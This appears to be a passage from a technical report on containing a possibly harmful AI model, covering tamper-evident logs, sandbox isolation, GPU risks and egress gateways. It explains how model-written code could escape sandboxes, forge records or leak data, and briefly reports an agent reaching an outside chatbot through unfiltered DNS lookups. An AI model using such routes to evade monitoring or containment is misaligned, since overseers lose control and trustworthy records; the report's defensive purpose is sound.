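2. *h*₃₋₄ = H(*h*₃ ‖ *h*₄)
3. *h*₁₋₄ = H(*h*₁₋₂ ‖ *h*₃₋₄)
4. H(*h*₁₋₄ ‖ *h*₅₋₈), which must equal *R*₈

To substitute a different entry 3 undetected, the log keeper would have to find two inputs with the same digest. The auditor never sees the other seven entries, which is useful when a log contains dangerous material that the operator does not want to share.

A tree can also prove that a longer log extends a shorter one. Suppose the auditor saw the log when it had six entries and kept its root, *R*₆ = H(*h*₁₋₄ ‖ *h*₅₋₆). The log now has eight entries and the root *R*₈. The log keeper supplies *h*₁₋₄, *h*₅₋₆ and *h*₇₋₈, and the auditor makes two checks:

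- H(*h*₁₋₄ ‖ *h*₅₋₆) must equal *R*₆.
- H(*h*₁₋₄ ‖ H(*h*₅₋₆ ‖ *h*₇₋₈)) must equal *R*₈.

The hashes *h*₁₋₄ and *h*₅₋₆ fix the first six entries, and both roots are computed from these hashes. If both checks succeed, the log keeper has added entries 7 and 8 without changing the first six.

Doubling the length of a log adds only one hash to the proof that an entry is in it. For a log of a billion entries, the proof is about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. Stored proofs can be larger because of how software encodes them. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (Yağız, Horasan and Yurttakal, 2026) reports tests in which proofs of about 14 hashes averaged 1,006 bytes, although the hashes alone need only 448.

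If replies in the running example average 280 tokens, the model produces about 11 a second, or a million a day, and would take almost three years to produce a billion. Crosby and Wallach added 1,750 events a second on one processor core, so a single core could build the tree fast enough. The method also works on a very large scale. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates websites use to prove their identity, has used Merkle trees since the standard RFC 6962 appeared in 2013.

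The Agent Flight Recorder groups events into batches, builds a Merkle tree over each batch and links the batches in a hash chain by computing *R*ₜ = H(*M*ₜ ‖ *R*ₜ₋₁), where *M*ₜ is the root of the tree for batch *t*. A missing batch therefore breaks the chain. Each event contains the action the model proposed, the verdicts of any safety rules, any human approval, the command that ran and its effects. It also identifies the data and code involved and any other agent that delegated the task. Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for plain text logging, which is negligible next to the time a model needs to write a command.

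The recorder encrypts each event with a separate key, so the operator can show an auditor three events out of a thousand. It leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly for privacy and contractual reasons. An operator who hosts a model because it may do harm has good reason to keep that text too.

### Different histories for different readers

*Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) considers log keepers who might gain by omitting a record, or by adding it and later removing it. A reader who saved an earlier root can detect the removal. But a dishonest log keeper can also maintain two logs from the start.

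Suppose a sandbox reached a company's server because of a mistake in the gateway's rules, and an administrator at the operator wants to hide it. The security team sees a log in which entry 7 reads "connection allowed", while an outside investigator sees one in which it reads "connection blocked". Both logs have valid roots, and each can grow for years with valid proofs that it extends its own earlier versions. Neither reader can detect the deception until someone compares the two roots.

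Crosby and Wallach therefore require clients to forward the signed roots they receive to auditors, who compare them. At least one auditor must be incorruptible. They add that even good cryptography won't expose tampering if nobody ever examines the log.

A *witness* is an independent party that remembers the last root it signed and signs a new one only after checking a proof that the new log extends the old one. If readers accept only roots with the witness's signature, the log keeper cannot maintain two histories without the witness's help. *Anchoring* means publishing a root to a party that the log keeper does not control. In both cases the outside party receives only digests, not the model's output.

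Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this by making two versions of a log that shared a beginning and then diverged. They split the log at ten different positions. Each time, the checker found nothing wrong with either version until it compared them with anchored roots, and then it detected the split.

An operator can choose between three places for the roots, which differ mainly in whom a reader has to trust.

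| Where the roots go | Whom a reader must trust | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider's own digest files | The provider | The provider could rewrite the records and the digests together, unless someone kept earlier copies |
| Independent witness or timestamping service | The witness | Everyone has to accept the same witness in advance |
| Public ledger | No single party, but the ledger must keep running and its history must stay final | Readers must know which account on the ledger is the operator's |

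Amazon Web Services offers digest files for CloudTrail, its record of activity in a customer's account. These files help detect an intruder's edits to the stored records, but they are weak evidence in a dispute with Amazon, because Amazon produced them.

A public ledger, or blockchain, is a record that many independent computers copy and none can rewrite alone. Bindschaedler and colleagues sent 100 roots to a test network and measured the workload. From this, they estimated that anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost about $6,885 on the main Ethereum network and about $2.30 on a secondary network that bundles transactions before settling them on the main one. Many secondary networks depend on a single machine to order transactions, so an outage could delay an anchor.

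They tested only the ledger, so their comparison of the options rests on reasoning. They do not recommend the ledger for everyone. In their view, a hash chain with write-once storage is enough for an internal audit, and a witness or timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler for parties who already agree on an auditor. Most operators of harmful models know who will read their logs (their own security team and perhaps a regulator or a client), so a witness independent of both the operator and the provider should usually be enough.

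Schneier and Kelsey also suggest that several machines regularly record one another's latest digests in their own logs, so an intruder who wants to rewrite one log has to alter the others too. An operator could do this between the request gateway, the inference node and the egress gateway with almost no overhead. It gives little protection from the provider if all three run in the same cloud.

### What no construction proves

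A proof covers only the entries in a log and cannot reveal an unrecorded event. Bindschaedler and colleagues list completeness as a non-goal. If an agent's action bypasses the recorder, it leaves no entry and no gap in the chain. Nitro monitors 68 system calls and records no others. Comparing separate logs of the same event can reveal some omissions. If the egress gateway recorded a connection that the sandbox's log lacks, the sandbox's log is incomplete.

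A valid tag also doesn't make an entry true. In a 2006 message that Travis H. quotes in *Interesting bit of a quote*, Kelsey warns that these logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written". For example, code in the sandbox could report that a command failed when it had succeeded, and the logger would still give the false report a valid tag. Records that the harness and the egress gateway make themselves are better evidence than anything the sandbox reports about itself. For human approvals, Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that the approver cryptographically sign the specific action, because a name typed into a field proves very little.

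After a takeover, the intruder controls what the machine logs. New entries may be invented even though the chain is unbroken and the tags are valid. Auditors often don't know when the takeover happened. If the first suspicious event is at 14:00 but the intruder could have entered at any time after 13:00, the auditor can rely on the proofs only for entries up to 13:00. Later entries may be true, but the auditor needs other evidence for them, such as records from a machine the intruder did not reach.

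Finally, until the log keeper anchors a root that covers the newest entries, an intruder who controls the log can remove or rewrite them without contradicting any published digest. The table shows the most the operator could lose in the running example if the sandbox also produces 10,000 system-call records a second and no copy has yet reached the log store. The costs assume the secondary network's estimated price of about a quarter of a cent per anchor.

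| Anchoring interval | Replies at risk | Text at risk | System-call records at risk | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One second | about 11 | 12.8 kilobytes | 10,000 | about $198 |
| One minute | about 690 | 768 kilobytes | 600,000 | about $3.30 |

An anchor preserves 32 bytes, not the entries. If the operator loses every copy of the entries, the anchor proves only that a log once existed. The entries therefore have to be copied to the log store as well as anchored.

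Even one second is long enough to hide harm, because a slow link can carry a stolen key or a destructive command in milliseconds. For the model's commands, the operator can avoid the window by having the harness pass each command to the sandbox only after the log store confirms that it has saved it. A delay of 50 milliseconds per command hardly matters when the model takes seconds to write one. System calls are too frequent for this. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, NoDrop, a logger that makes programs wait for the log so that no records are lost, had on average more than ten times Nitro's overhead, even though it only had to write to the same machine.

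## Compute isolation in benchmarks and security research

System calls are too frequent for a remote log store to confirm one by one, and they are also the main route by which sandboxed code could attack the host machine. If the kernel that handles them has a bug, a malicious call may give that code control of the whole machine. Sandboxes differ mainly in which software handles these calls, so a good way to compare them is to follow a call to open a file through each type.

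### Containers with system-call filters

In an ordinary container, the request goes to the host's kernel. A filter called *seccomp* checks it against a list of permitted system calls. If the call is on the list, the kernel looks for the file among those the container can access and opens it.

A single bug in the kernel code behind any permitted system call can let sandboxed code reach the host. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which describes a sandbox for AI agents, points out that such a bug affects every container on the machine because they all share the kernel. The filter puts some of the kernel's code out of reach, but useful programs need many different calls, so it has to permit many of them.

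*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a stricter filter for commands that AI agents run. The kernel enforces fixed rules, such as which folders a command may read, and a supervisor outside the sandbox handles cases that depend on circumstances, such as which server a connection leads to. Wang and Zheng tested it on a workstation with a six-core AMD Ryzen 5 processor and 8 GB of memory. Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a command. Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory, handled about 75,000 requests a second with or without it. When the supervisor had to check network messages, sending 256 bytes and receiving a reply took 55 microseconds instead of 20. Docker, the best-known container software, took about 44 times as long as Sandlock to start a command and reduced Redis's throughput by about a quarter, but did not slow the network messages.

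Sandlock also passed ten checks, such as blocking access to a forbidden file. The checks show that the rules work but don't test whether an attacker could break the kernel that enforces them. Wang and Zheng exclude kernel bugs from their threat model and recommend a microVM where hostile tenants share a machine. An operator who expects hostile code from the model has the same reason to use one.

### gVisor

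gVisor, an open-source project from Google, puts a second kernel between the container and the host. This kernel, the Sentry, is an ordinary program that reimplements most of Linux's system calls. When code in the container asks to open a file, the host's kernel redirects the request to the Sentry, which handles it. *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) describes a second component, the Gofer, which passes file requests on to the host. The Sentry can also make system calls of its own, but a seccomp filter limits which ones.

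To reach the host through system calls, code must therefore take over the Sentry and then find a bug in the host's kernel that the Sentry's few permitted calls can trigger. gVisor's *GPU Support* gives the example of CVE-2022-0185, a Linux flaw that allowed escapes from containers. Under gVisor, the Sentry answers the calls involved, and the filter would block them even if an attacker controlled the Sentry.

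gVisor still relies on the host for part of its work, which is why *Securing Operating Systems* rates its isolation below that of a virtual machine. gVisor also lacks some system calls, so programs that depend on them fail, as *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) notes.

### MicroVMs

A *microVM* is a small virtual machine with its own kernel and very few virtual devices. When code inside it opens a file, that kernel handles the operation. The host becomes involved only when the kernel needs data from the virtual disk and sends a request to the *virtual machine monitor*, a program on the host that imitates the disk and the other devices. Amazon's Firecracker is a monitor that imitates only a handful of devices. Kata Containers runs each container in its own lightweight virtual machine.

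If the code takes over the microVM's kernel, it still controls only the microVM. To reach the host, it needs another bug, either in the monitor or in KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that uses processor features to run virtual machines. Prasakis (2026) makes this case for microVMs in *SideKernel* but adds that their security also depends on how well developers implement them.

*Goldilocks Isolation* (Moore and Zenla, 2025) objects that KVM is part of the host's Linux kernel, so the whole kernel remains in the trusted computing base. It cites attacks in which Kata and Firecracker forwarded harmful operations to that kernel. Moore and Zenla work for Edera, which sells a product built on a different hypervisor, but their objection is fair because a microVM reduces the number of ways to reach the host's kernel without reducing the amount of code in it.

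MicroVMs are already commonly used to isolate agents. According to *Tide* (2026), platforms such as Amazon Bedrock AgentCore and E2B give each agent its own microVM. These platforms run the harness and the commands it executes in the same microVM. This is risky for an operator testing a harmful model, because code that takes over the microVM could also alter what the harness does and records. Keeping the harness at the request gateway and sending only the commands to the microVM is safer.

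### Whole physical servers

On a rented physical server with no hypervisor, the operator's own kernel opens the model file. Code that takes over this kernel controls the host, and the only remaining barriers are the provider's network card and firmware. Renting a whole server therefore does not contain the model's code, so the operator has to add a microVM or another sandbox.

MicroVMs are easier to run on a physical server. KVM needs the processor's virtualisation features, and most rented machines are themselves virtual machines without access to them. Moore and Zenla explain that the customer needs either a physical server or *nested virtualisation*, in which the provider lets a virtual machine run others inside it. When they wrote, Amazon's physical servers started at just over $4 an hour. They compare this with less than a cent an hour for the smallest virtual machine, but the physical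 server is much larger and can hold many sandboxes.

### What each layer costs

Moore and Zenla compared the systems on a physical server with an eight-core Intel Xeon processor and 16 GB of memory, averaging five runs of each test. The table gives their results for the four existing products under ordinary Linux with KVM. The last row is calculated from their percentages relative to Edera. They call Edera "59% faster" than gVisor and "52% faster" than Kata, which can be read two ways, so the table shows both.

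| | Docker | gVisor | Kata Containers | Firecracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to start a container | 572 ms | 684 ms | 1,913 ms | 2,422 ms |
| Prime-number test, events per second | 368 | 367 | 367 | 184 |
| Time to compile the Linux kernel, relative to Docker | 1 | 1.7 or 2.6 | 1.6 or 2.2 | Did not run |

The start times are less precise than they look. Running Edera's hypervisor on the server instead changed the same Docker container's start time to 381 milliseconds, a bigger change than the difference between Docker and gVisor in the table. Firecracker's 2.4 seconds is longer than the boot times in *Tracekit Box*, which are in the low hundreds of milliseconds, because Moore and Zenla measured the time until the container was running, while the shorter figures cover only the virtual machine's boot.

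Isolation barely slows pure calculation, because calculation needs few system calls. Firecracker's result is almost exactly half of the others, which suggests it used only two of its four virtual processors. Moore and Zenla also suspect a configuration problem, so this figure is weak evidence of Firecracker's own performance.

The designs differ on work that makes many system calls. In a test of the nginx web server over 10,000 requests, Moore and Zenla report 15 milliseconds for Docker, 18 for Edera, close to that for Kata, and 220 for gVisor. gVisor was also the slowest at creating processes. Kata and Firecracker created them faster than Docker, probably because a microVM's kernel can create a process without involving the host. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox*, the documentation for its gVisor service, warns that programs with many small file operations may need more powerful machines.

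This overhead matters less for AI agents than the benchmarks suggest, because an agent spends much of its time waiting for the model. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) reports on nine agents that a healthcare technology company runs on Google Cloud. gVisor added roughly 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and slowed sequential file reads by 20% to 40%. The model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to answer, and Maiti found no meaningful effect on the agents' response times.

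In the running example, suppose the operator runs 1,000 test tasks, 64 at a time, each in a new Firecracker microVM. Each task starts 1.85 seconds later than it would in Docker. The tasks run in 16 rounds, so the whole test takes about 30 seconds longer. The operator could avoid this delay by starting the microVMs in advance. Start time is therefore a weak reason to choose a container for code written by a harmful model. A better reason is that the test could take twice as long in a microVM if the tasks compile large programs.

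### What a GPU changes

Part of NVIDIA's large GPU driver runs inside the kernel. Programs send the driver instructions through `ioctl`, a general-purpose system call for device-specific requests. The driver has to interpret the complicated data in these requests with the kernel's full privileges. gVisor's documentation calls `ioctl` a source of many bugs in any kernel.

GPU access undoes part of gVisor's protection. The Sentry cannot imitate an NVIDIA driver, so it copies each supported GPU request and passes it to the real driver on the host. gVisor still blocks unsupported requests and protects against other Linux flaws. However, if the driver mishandles a supported request, an attacker can exploit that flaw through gVisor. gVisor's guidance is therefore to keep the driver up to date, but each version of gVisor works only with certain driver versions. *Steerability via constraints* (2026)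 still described gVisor's GPU support in July 2026 as experimental and behind NVIDIA's releases. Google Cloud ensures that its service supports the latest driver, but an operator who installs gVisor independently may have to wait before applying a security fix.

A GPU also has *direct memory access*, which means it can read and write the computer's main memory without going through the processor. A kernel that checks every system call does not detect these transfers. The usual barrier is the *IOMMU*, a hardware unit that translates the addresses a device uses and confines it to its assigned memory. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes an experiment that relied on the IOMMU. Five of the 33 target virtual machines had a GPU, and the researchers placed each GPU in an IOMMU group with no other device.

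Giving a virtual machine direct control of a GPU is called *passthrough*. The host's NVIDIA driver must first release the GPU, and Kubernetes' *KubeVirt VFIO GPU passthrough* explains that the driver cannot do this while any program on the host is using the GPU. The virtual machine then loads its own NVIDIA driver. This isolates better than a container, because a bug in that driver gives an attacker control of only the virtual machine. To get further, the attacker would have to defeat the IOMMU, the hypervisor or the GPU's firmware.

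Support for passthrough in microVMs varies. Another version of Google Cloud's documentation states that the microVMs in its sandbox service don't support GPUs. The cloud company Northflank advertises GPUs in sandboxes based on Kata or gVisor. A code change proposed by June 2026 adds basic passthrough to Firecracker, so an operator should check whether the release it installs includes the feature. Even if it does, passthrough adds a complex physical device to the microVM, which weakens Firecracker's main security advantage of having few devices.

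### Sharing one GPU

OpenStack's *Attaching physical PCI devices to guests* explains that passthrough gives one virtual machine exclusive use of the whole device. Providers who want to rent one GPU to several customers need another method.

The simplest way to share a GPU is *time-sharing*, in which programs take turns on it. Google Cloud advises against this for sandboxed containers because the GPU does not fully isolate them from each other. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature divides some data-centre GPUs into parts, each with its own memory and processing units. This isolates programs better, but the parts are still on one chip, and containers that use them on the same host also share the host's GPU driver. gVisor does not support the device files that control MIG, so an operator may be unable to use the two together.

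A model with 1 TB of weights needs all eight GPUs in a server, so the operator in the running example has no spare GPU capacity to share. Smaller models can fit on part of a GPU, which is cheaper to rent than a whole one. For a model whose refusals have been removed, the saving is probably not worth the extra exposure from sharing the GPU.

### Keeping the model's code away from the GPU

The sandbox has to contain hostile code, and a microVM with few devices does this well with modest overhead. A GPU adds a complex driver or device to the sandbox's boundary, but most commands a model writes don't need a GPU because they edit files, install packages, run programs or contact other machines.

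Inference needs GPUs, but the inference node runs only software that the operator chose. Operators therefore usually run inference on a dedicated GPU node and run code the model writes in microVMs on a separate server without GPUs. *Tide* describes agent platforms with the same basic division, in which the agent's microVM calls the model as a separate service.

Moore and Zenla gave most of their tests four virtual processors and 4 GB of memory each. With the same resources per session, the second server needs 256 GB of memory for the microVMs of 64 sessions. It can have fewer than 256 processors, because a sandbox is idle while the model writes its next command. The operator should rent a physical server or a virtual machine that supports nested virtualisation. Either costs little compared with eight data-centre GPUs.

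The inference node still needs protection. Its software processes prompts from clients and results from the sandbox, and a bug in that software could let a specially written input take over the node. This is a smaller risk than letting the model run any command on the machine that holds its weights.

The division doesn't work for tests in which the model needs a GPU, such as training another model or writing faster GPU code. The operator can then give the sandbox's virtual machine a whole GPU by passthrough, on a server that holds no valuable weights and has no other tenants. The provider should clear and check the server before anyone else uses it.

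### Disclosed flaws in container software

Benchmarks measure an isolation layer's performance overhead, not its strength. The evidence on strength comes mostly from security researchers who find and report flaws. A reported flaw proves that a layer could fail, but is weak evidence of how often it will. The number of known flaws also depends on how many people have looked for them, so a product with no known flaws may be well built or just little studied.

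Moore and Zenla examined seven container escape flaws from 2022 to 2024 and concluded, without testing, that a virtual machine boundary like Edera's would have stopped all of them. They left out flaws specific to other isolation techniques, which makes that result less surprising. The analysis supports the claim that a separate kernel stops attacks on a shared one, but it does not measure how often hypervisors fail. Abdollahi and colleagues note that AI agents have already exploited misconfigurations and software bugs to escape both containers and virtual machines.

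The most relevant flaws for rented GPUs were in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which connects containers to their host's GPUs and needs high privileges on the host to do so. In 2024, the security company Wiz disclosed CVE-2024-0132, which let a malicious container take over the host. A later flaw, CVE-2025-23359, bypassed the fix for the first. The Hacker News (2025) gives their severity as 9.0 and 8.3 on the standard ten-point scale.

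In July 2025 Wiz disclosed a third flaw, CVE-2025-23266, also rated 9.0. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that the danger was greatest in AI cloud services that run different customers' containers on the same GPU hosts. One customer could have taken over a host and then read or altered the data and models of every other customer on it. Wiz estimated that the flaw affected 37% of cloud environments. That figure counts environments with the vulnerable software, whether or not anyone attacked them, and many may have run only their own trusted containers.

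NVIDIA fixed the third flaw with version 1.17.8 of the toolkit. It published its security bulletin on 15 July 2025, 59 days after receiving the report. The GPU Operator, a related product, installs the toolkit on groups of machines. The Hacker News lists version 25.3.1 of the Operator as fixed, but Wiz lists it as affected, so a later version is the safer choice.

A tenant's options for dealing with such a flaw depend on the form of rental. A tenant who rents a container on a shared host cannot update the toolkit, because it belongs to the provider. The tenant can ask which version the provider runs, but would have to trust the answer and would have had little reason to ask before NVIDIA published its bulletin. On a whole server or in a virtual machine, the tenant can install the update. An attacker who took over a virtual machine would also need a second flaw to get out of it. Wiz advises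 its readers to assume that a vulnerability exists and to have at least one strong barrier, such as virtualisation.

Renting the whole machine does not remove the flaw. Wiz advises prioritizing fixes for hosts that start containers from untrusted or public images. Operators should therefore never let the model build or choose a container image that the inference node will run.

### Leaks and faults in GPU memory

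In January 2024, Sorensen and Khlaaf of the security company Trail of Bits disclosed *LeftoverLocals*, a flaw in which some GPUs did not clear a small, fast area of working memory between programs. The next program could read what the last one had left there, which matters because a shared GPU may hold several customers' data. The researchers used the flaw to reconstruct another user's conversation with a language model. It affected GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination, but the researchers did not find it in NVIDIA's. AMD rated it medium severity and planned an optional mode that clears the memory.

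An operator who rents AMD GPUs should ask whether that mode is on. With any rented GPU, a tenant cannot see whether the provider has cleared its memory between rentals. The operator can reduce the risk by renting whole GPUs, overwriting their memory at the end of the rental and, if the provider allows it, restarting the server.

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) showed that one program could change another program's data on the same GPU by flipping bits in memory, turning a stored 0 into a 1 or the reverse. On an NVIDIA A6000, a single flip in a model's weights could reduce an image classifier's accuracy from about 80% to less than 1%. Users were exposed if they shared such a GPU with an untrusted program while error correction was off. NVIDIA recommended turning on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the hardware can repair a single flip. On the A6000, ECC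 slowed inference by up to 10% and used about 6% of the memory.

The researchers found no flips on an A100, a data-centre GPU with a different type of memory. This suggests that the risk is greater on the cheaper workstation cards that some clouds rent out, although one negative result does not prove that a GPU is immune. An operator can check that ECC is on and record its error counts in the log. In a safety test, an unnoticed change to the model is a greater concern than theft. If a flip altered the weights halfway through, the operator would unknowingly be testing two different models. Recomputing a sample of replies on a second machine, as Rinberg and colleagues propose for a different purpose, might reveal the change. Checking a digest of the weights file would not, because the file on disk would be unchanged.

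## Network controls in prototypes and tests

A microVM keeps the model's code off the host but does not control which outside machines the code contacts. The egress gateway controls those connections, and how well it works depends on details such as which machine handles DNS lookups.

### One request through a default-deny gateway

*Tracekit Box* describes these details fully enough to follow a single request from start to finish. Its author, Bravish Ghosh of Cygnux Labs, published version 0 of the open-source system in October 2026. It runs each job in a Firecracker microVM that has no network card, so the code inside has no direct route to any network. The microVM can reach its host only through *vsock*, a direct channel between a virtual machine and the machine it runs on. Three vsock ports are available:

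- Port 1024 carries commands from the host to the microVM, and the results back.
- Port 1025 carries web requests from the microVM to the gateway, a program on the host.
- Port 1026 gives the microVM its start-up settings once and then closes.

Suppose the model runs a command that installs a Python package from pypi.org, a public package index. A small program inside the microVM passes the request to the gateway, which then works through these steps:

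1. It looks for pypi.org on the *allowlist*, the operator's list of permitted destinations.
2. It looks up the numerical address that belongs to the name.
3. It checks that the address is a public one.
4. It asks a separate program, the *signer*, whether the policy permits the connection. The signer records its decision with a digital signature.
5. It connects to the address it has just checked.
6. It reads the opening message of the encrypted session and confirms that the installer is asking for pypi.org.
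7. If the destination needs a credential, it replaces a placeholder in the request with the real one.

Name lookups need control because they can carry data. The domain name system (DNS) answers a lookup by passing the name to a server that the domain's owner chooses, so the owner can read whatever the name contains. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its agents had reached an outside chatbot through lookups that its network filter did not cover. Tracekit Box has no network card, so code inside it cannot make lookups. The gateway also waits for approval before looking up a name that is not on the allowlist.

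The address check protects internal machines. On most clouds, a virtual machine can contact a *metadata service* at a fixed address, usually 169.254.169.254. This service may provide temporary credentials for the operator's cloud account. The gateway refuses this address, all private addresses and the host's own addresses, even if the allowlist includes them. It also connects to the address it checked, because a second lookup could return a different one.

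This check can miss the public address of a rented virtual machine. On many clouds, that address exists only in the provider's network, so the host cannot detect it and the gateway will not refuse it unless the operator enters it by hand.

Many websites can share one IP address, so the gateway has to check the first message of each encrypted web connection. This message, which is part of a protocol called TLS, normally names the destination site in readable form. The gateway refuses the connection if this name is encrypted or differs from the one in the original request. Some programs based on the Chromium browser encrypt the name, so they may fail.

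An allowlist also has to match names exactly. Docker's *Network policies* requires one entry for example.com and another for all its subdomains. Operators who find this inconvenient may be tempted to add broad entries. GitLab, which hosts code and runs AI agents on it, offers a ready-made list of well over 100 domains in *Remote execution environment sandbox*. One entry covers every storage area under an Amazon domain, including those of other customers. GitLab warns that code could use these destinations to take data out, and it leaves the list off by default.

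When a destination is not on the allowlist, Tracekit Box normally holds the request for up to two minutes so that a person can approve it. NVIDIA's *Approve or Deny Agent Network Requests* describes a similar approval step in OpenShell, another sandbox for agents. This approach suits a developer supervising one agent better than a test of a harmful model, because Tracekit Box accepts up to 30 new approval requests a minute from each microVM. With 64 sessions, that could be 1,920 a minute, and a tired reviewer may approve the wrong one. A stricter setting refuses unlisted destinations immediately.

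### Credentials that stay outside the sandbox

Some tasks need a credential, such as a GitHub access token. A token is small enough to leak even under a rate limit, so it is safest to keep it out of the sandbox. Tracekit Box keeps the token on the host and gives the microVM a placeholder that ends in 32 random characters.

The operator ties each token to exact host names and to one *header*, a labelled line at the start of a web request. If a request to a permitted host has the placeholder in that header, the gateway replaces the placeholder with the real token. It blocks the placeholder anywhere else in the traffic it reads. It also removes the real token from replies, in case the site repeats it.

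The gateway must decrypt a request before editing it. It does so with certificates that the microVM trusts and that are valid only for the hosts tied to a token. By default, it does not decrypt connections to other encrypted sites, so it can read only their names and ports. The code could send a placeholder to one of these sites, but the placeholder would be useless to the recipient.

Substitution prevents the model from stealing the token but not from misusing it. If a token permits its holder to delete code, the model can ask GitHub to delete code, and the gateway will add the real token to the request. Operators should therefore create a separate token for each test, with as few permissions as the task needs.

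In the running example, the harness calls the model from the request gateway, so the sandbox needs no credential for the model. Platforms that run the harness inside the sandbox have to let model calls out. NVIDIA's *Which sandbox runtime routes all agent inference to a local GPU model* describes how OpenShell sends all model calls to one local address, where a router adds the credentials and forwards the calls to a model server on the customer's own hardware. OpenShell blocks other destinations by default. The document is a product description without test results, and it recommends exposing a GPU to the sandbox, which an operator of a harmful model should avoid.

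### How well Tracekit Box has done in tests

Ghosh tested the whole system on a virtual machine hosted by GitHub, with real microVMs and a real signer. All 13 checks passed, in 28.5 seconds including start-up.

| Area | Checks | What had to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | 4 | A permitted command runs. The signer refuses a command that would stop the signer. Two commands with unread input stop when the client interrupts them or is killed. |
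| Working files | 1 | The microVM receives the project's files but not its credentials file or version history. |
| Network | 4 | The microVM has no network card. A request to an unlisted site fails when nobody approves it. A package installation from pypi.org succeeds. The gateway refuses the metadata address. |
| Credentials | 2 | A test server receives the real token while the microVM sees only the placeholder. The gateway blocks the placeholder in any other header tested. |
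| Changes and records | 2 | Edits made in the microVM appear in a list of changes. The system applies them and exports a signed record that passes verification. |

Each check covers one example of its rule. For instance, only one metadata address is used to represent all the addresses the gateway should refuse. Ghosh covered more cases with 15 *fuzzing* tests, which feed a program large numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it breaks a stated rule. One checks that the gateway refuses a blocked address however the code writes it.

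Fuzzing found nine faults, and Ghosh fixed them all. Six were in the gateway. The most serious could have sent a real token to the wrong site while the signed record listed only the permitted one. Two others left some forbidden addresses reachable. The gateway has about 4,600 lines of code, short enough for a person to read, and reviewers had examined the software in several rounds. These faults are good evidence that even a small gateway needs fuzzing. One of the nine appeared only after the main round of fuzzing had ended, so more may remain.

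A demonstration session produced 102 signed records, including decisions on 7 commands and 39 connections. The signer's standard rules flagged all 39 connections as suspicious but allowed them. Because these flags do not distinguish dangerous connections from harmless ones, an operator would have to adjust the rules before using them for alerts.

The evidence is limited because Ghosh tested his own first version, on one machine and with scripted attempts. Nobody has yet reported asking a capable model to get out. Ghosh also did not measure how much the gateway slows connections. The system does not support GPUs, but it can still serve as a tool sandbox in the layout described earlier, where the GPUs are on a separate machine.

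Version 0 also runs Firecracker without its *jailer*, a program that restricts what the virtual machine monitor can do on the host. In the tested installation, the signer ran under the same user account as the rest of the system. Code that escaped the microVM through the monitor could therefore probably reach the signing key and forge records. *Tracekit Box* supports a separate account for the signer, which an operator of a harmful model should use.

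### A second layer outside the machine

Code that takes over the host also controls the gateway and can use the host's network card directly. A mistake in the gateway's rules can also let out traffic that should be blocked. The operator therefore needs a second set of rules enforced outside the host, preferably in the provider's network.

Clouds offer several kinds of network controls. A *security group* is a set of rules that the provider's network applies to traffic entering or leaving a virtual machine. *Private nodes* are machines that, by default, cannot exchange traffic with the public internet. In Kubernetes, software that runs containers across a group of machines, *network policies* list the connections each *pod* (a container or a small group of them) may make.

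The kernel of the machine that runs a pod usually enforces its network policies, so code that takes over the kernel can bypass them. A security group takes effect outside the machine and should still work after such an attack. Using only network policies gives an operator a second layer of protection against mistakes in the gateway, but little protection after code breaks out of the sandbox.

The second layer is also useless if the model's code can change it. Operators change cloud firewall rules by sending requests to the provider with an account credential. If the sandbox's host holds a credential with permission to edit those rules, code that takes over the host can edit them to let its own traffic out. The host should have its own account without that permission, and only a few administrators should be able to change the rules. Google Cloud similarly advises giving each agent a dedicated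 account with only the permissions its work requires.

A configuration file can create the same weakness. GitLab lets a project set its sandbox's network rules in a file stored with the project's code, and GitLab's *Project-level Network Access Control for Remote Flows* relies on code review to protect that file. The file can also list set-up commands, which GitLab runs before the sandbox starts and which can read the user's access tokens. An agent that could change the file without review could loosen its own restrictions. GitLab advises requiring a security reviewer's approval for each change. It also lets administrators set limits that a project cannot loosen, which is safer.

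### Fast networks, shared storage and downloads

GPU clusters often have a second, much faster network, such as InfiniBand, for models that run across several servers. It uses *remote direct memory access* (RDMA), in which network cards copy data directly between the memories of two machines. The kernel helps set up the connection but does not handle the data afterwards, so kernel firewall rules and network policies that depend on the kernel do not block this traffic. An operator could deny every outbound connection on the ordinary network and still leave the faster network open.

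The tool sandbox never needs the fast network, and the inference node in the running example does not need it either, because the model fits on a single eight-GPU server. The operator can rent a server without the fast network or keep the RDMA devices out of the virtual machine. If a model is too large for one server, the operator should ask the provider to put the operator's servers in a separate partition of the fast network, and then test whether they can reach anything outside that partition.

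Shared storage can also let data bypass the gateway. If the sandbox and a machine with internet access use the same network drive, the sandbox can write a file that the other machine reads and sends on, without either opening a forbidden connection. The inference node should therefore have read-only access to the weights, and the sandbox should have its own disk.

Tracekit Box copies the project's files to a new virtual disk for each job and returns only a list of changes. The signer approves or rejects each changed file before the host writes any of them. Changes to certain files, including those that tell other machines to run commands automatically, also need explicit consent. Without this check, the model could write an instruction in the sandbox that a connected machine carries out a day later.

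Software packages are the most common reason to give a sandbox network access. One solution is a live package mirror, whose own internet connection makes it a possible way out. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) recommends four precautions:

- Block all the mirror's functions that an ordinary download does not use, such as its administration pages.
- Let the mirror contact only the package sites it serves.
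- Watch for unusual traffic, such as long connections, large outward transfers and repeated requests for missing packages.
- Secure the mirror as if it faced the public internet.

The alternative is to stage the files in advance. A separate machine with internet access downloads the packages, checks their digests against a list the operator has approved, and copies them to a disk image. Each sandbox starts with a read-only copy of that image. The staging machine should hold no credentials, because installing a package can run the package author's code.

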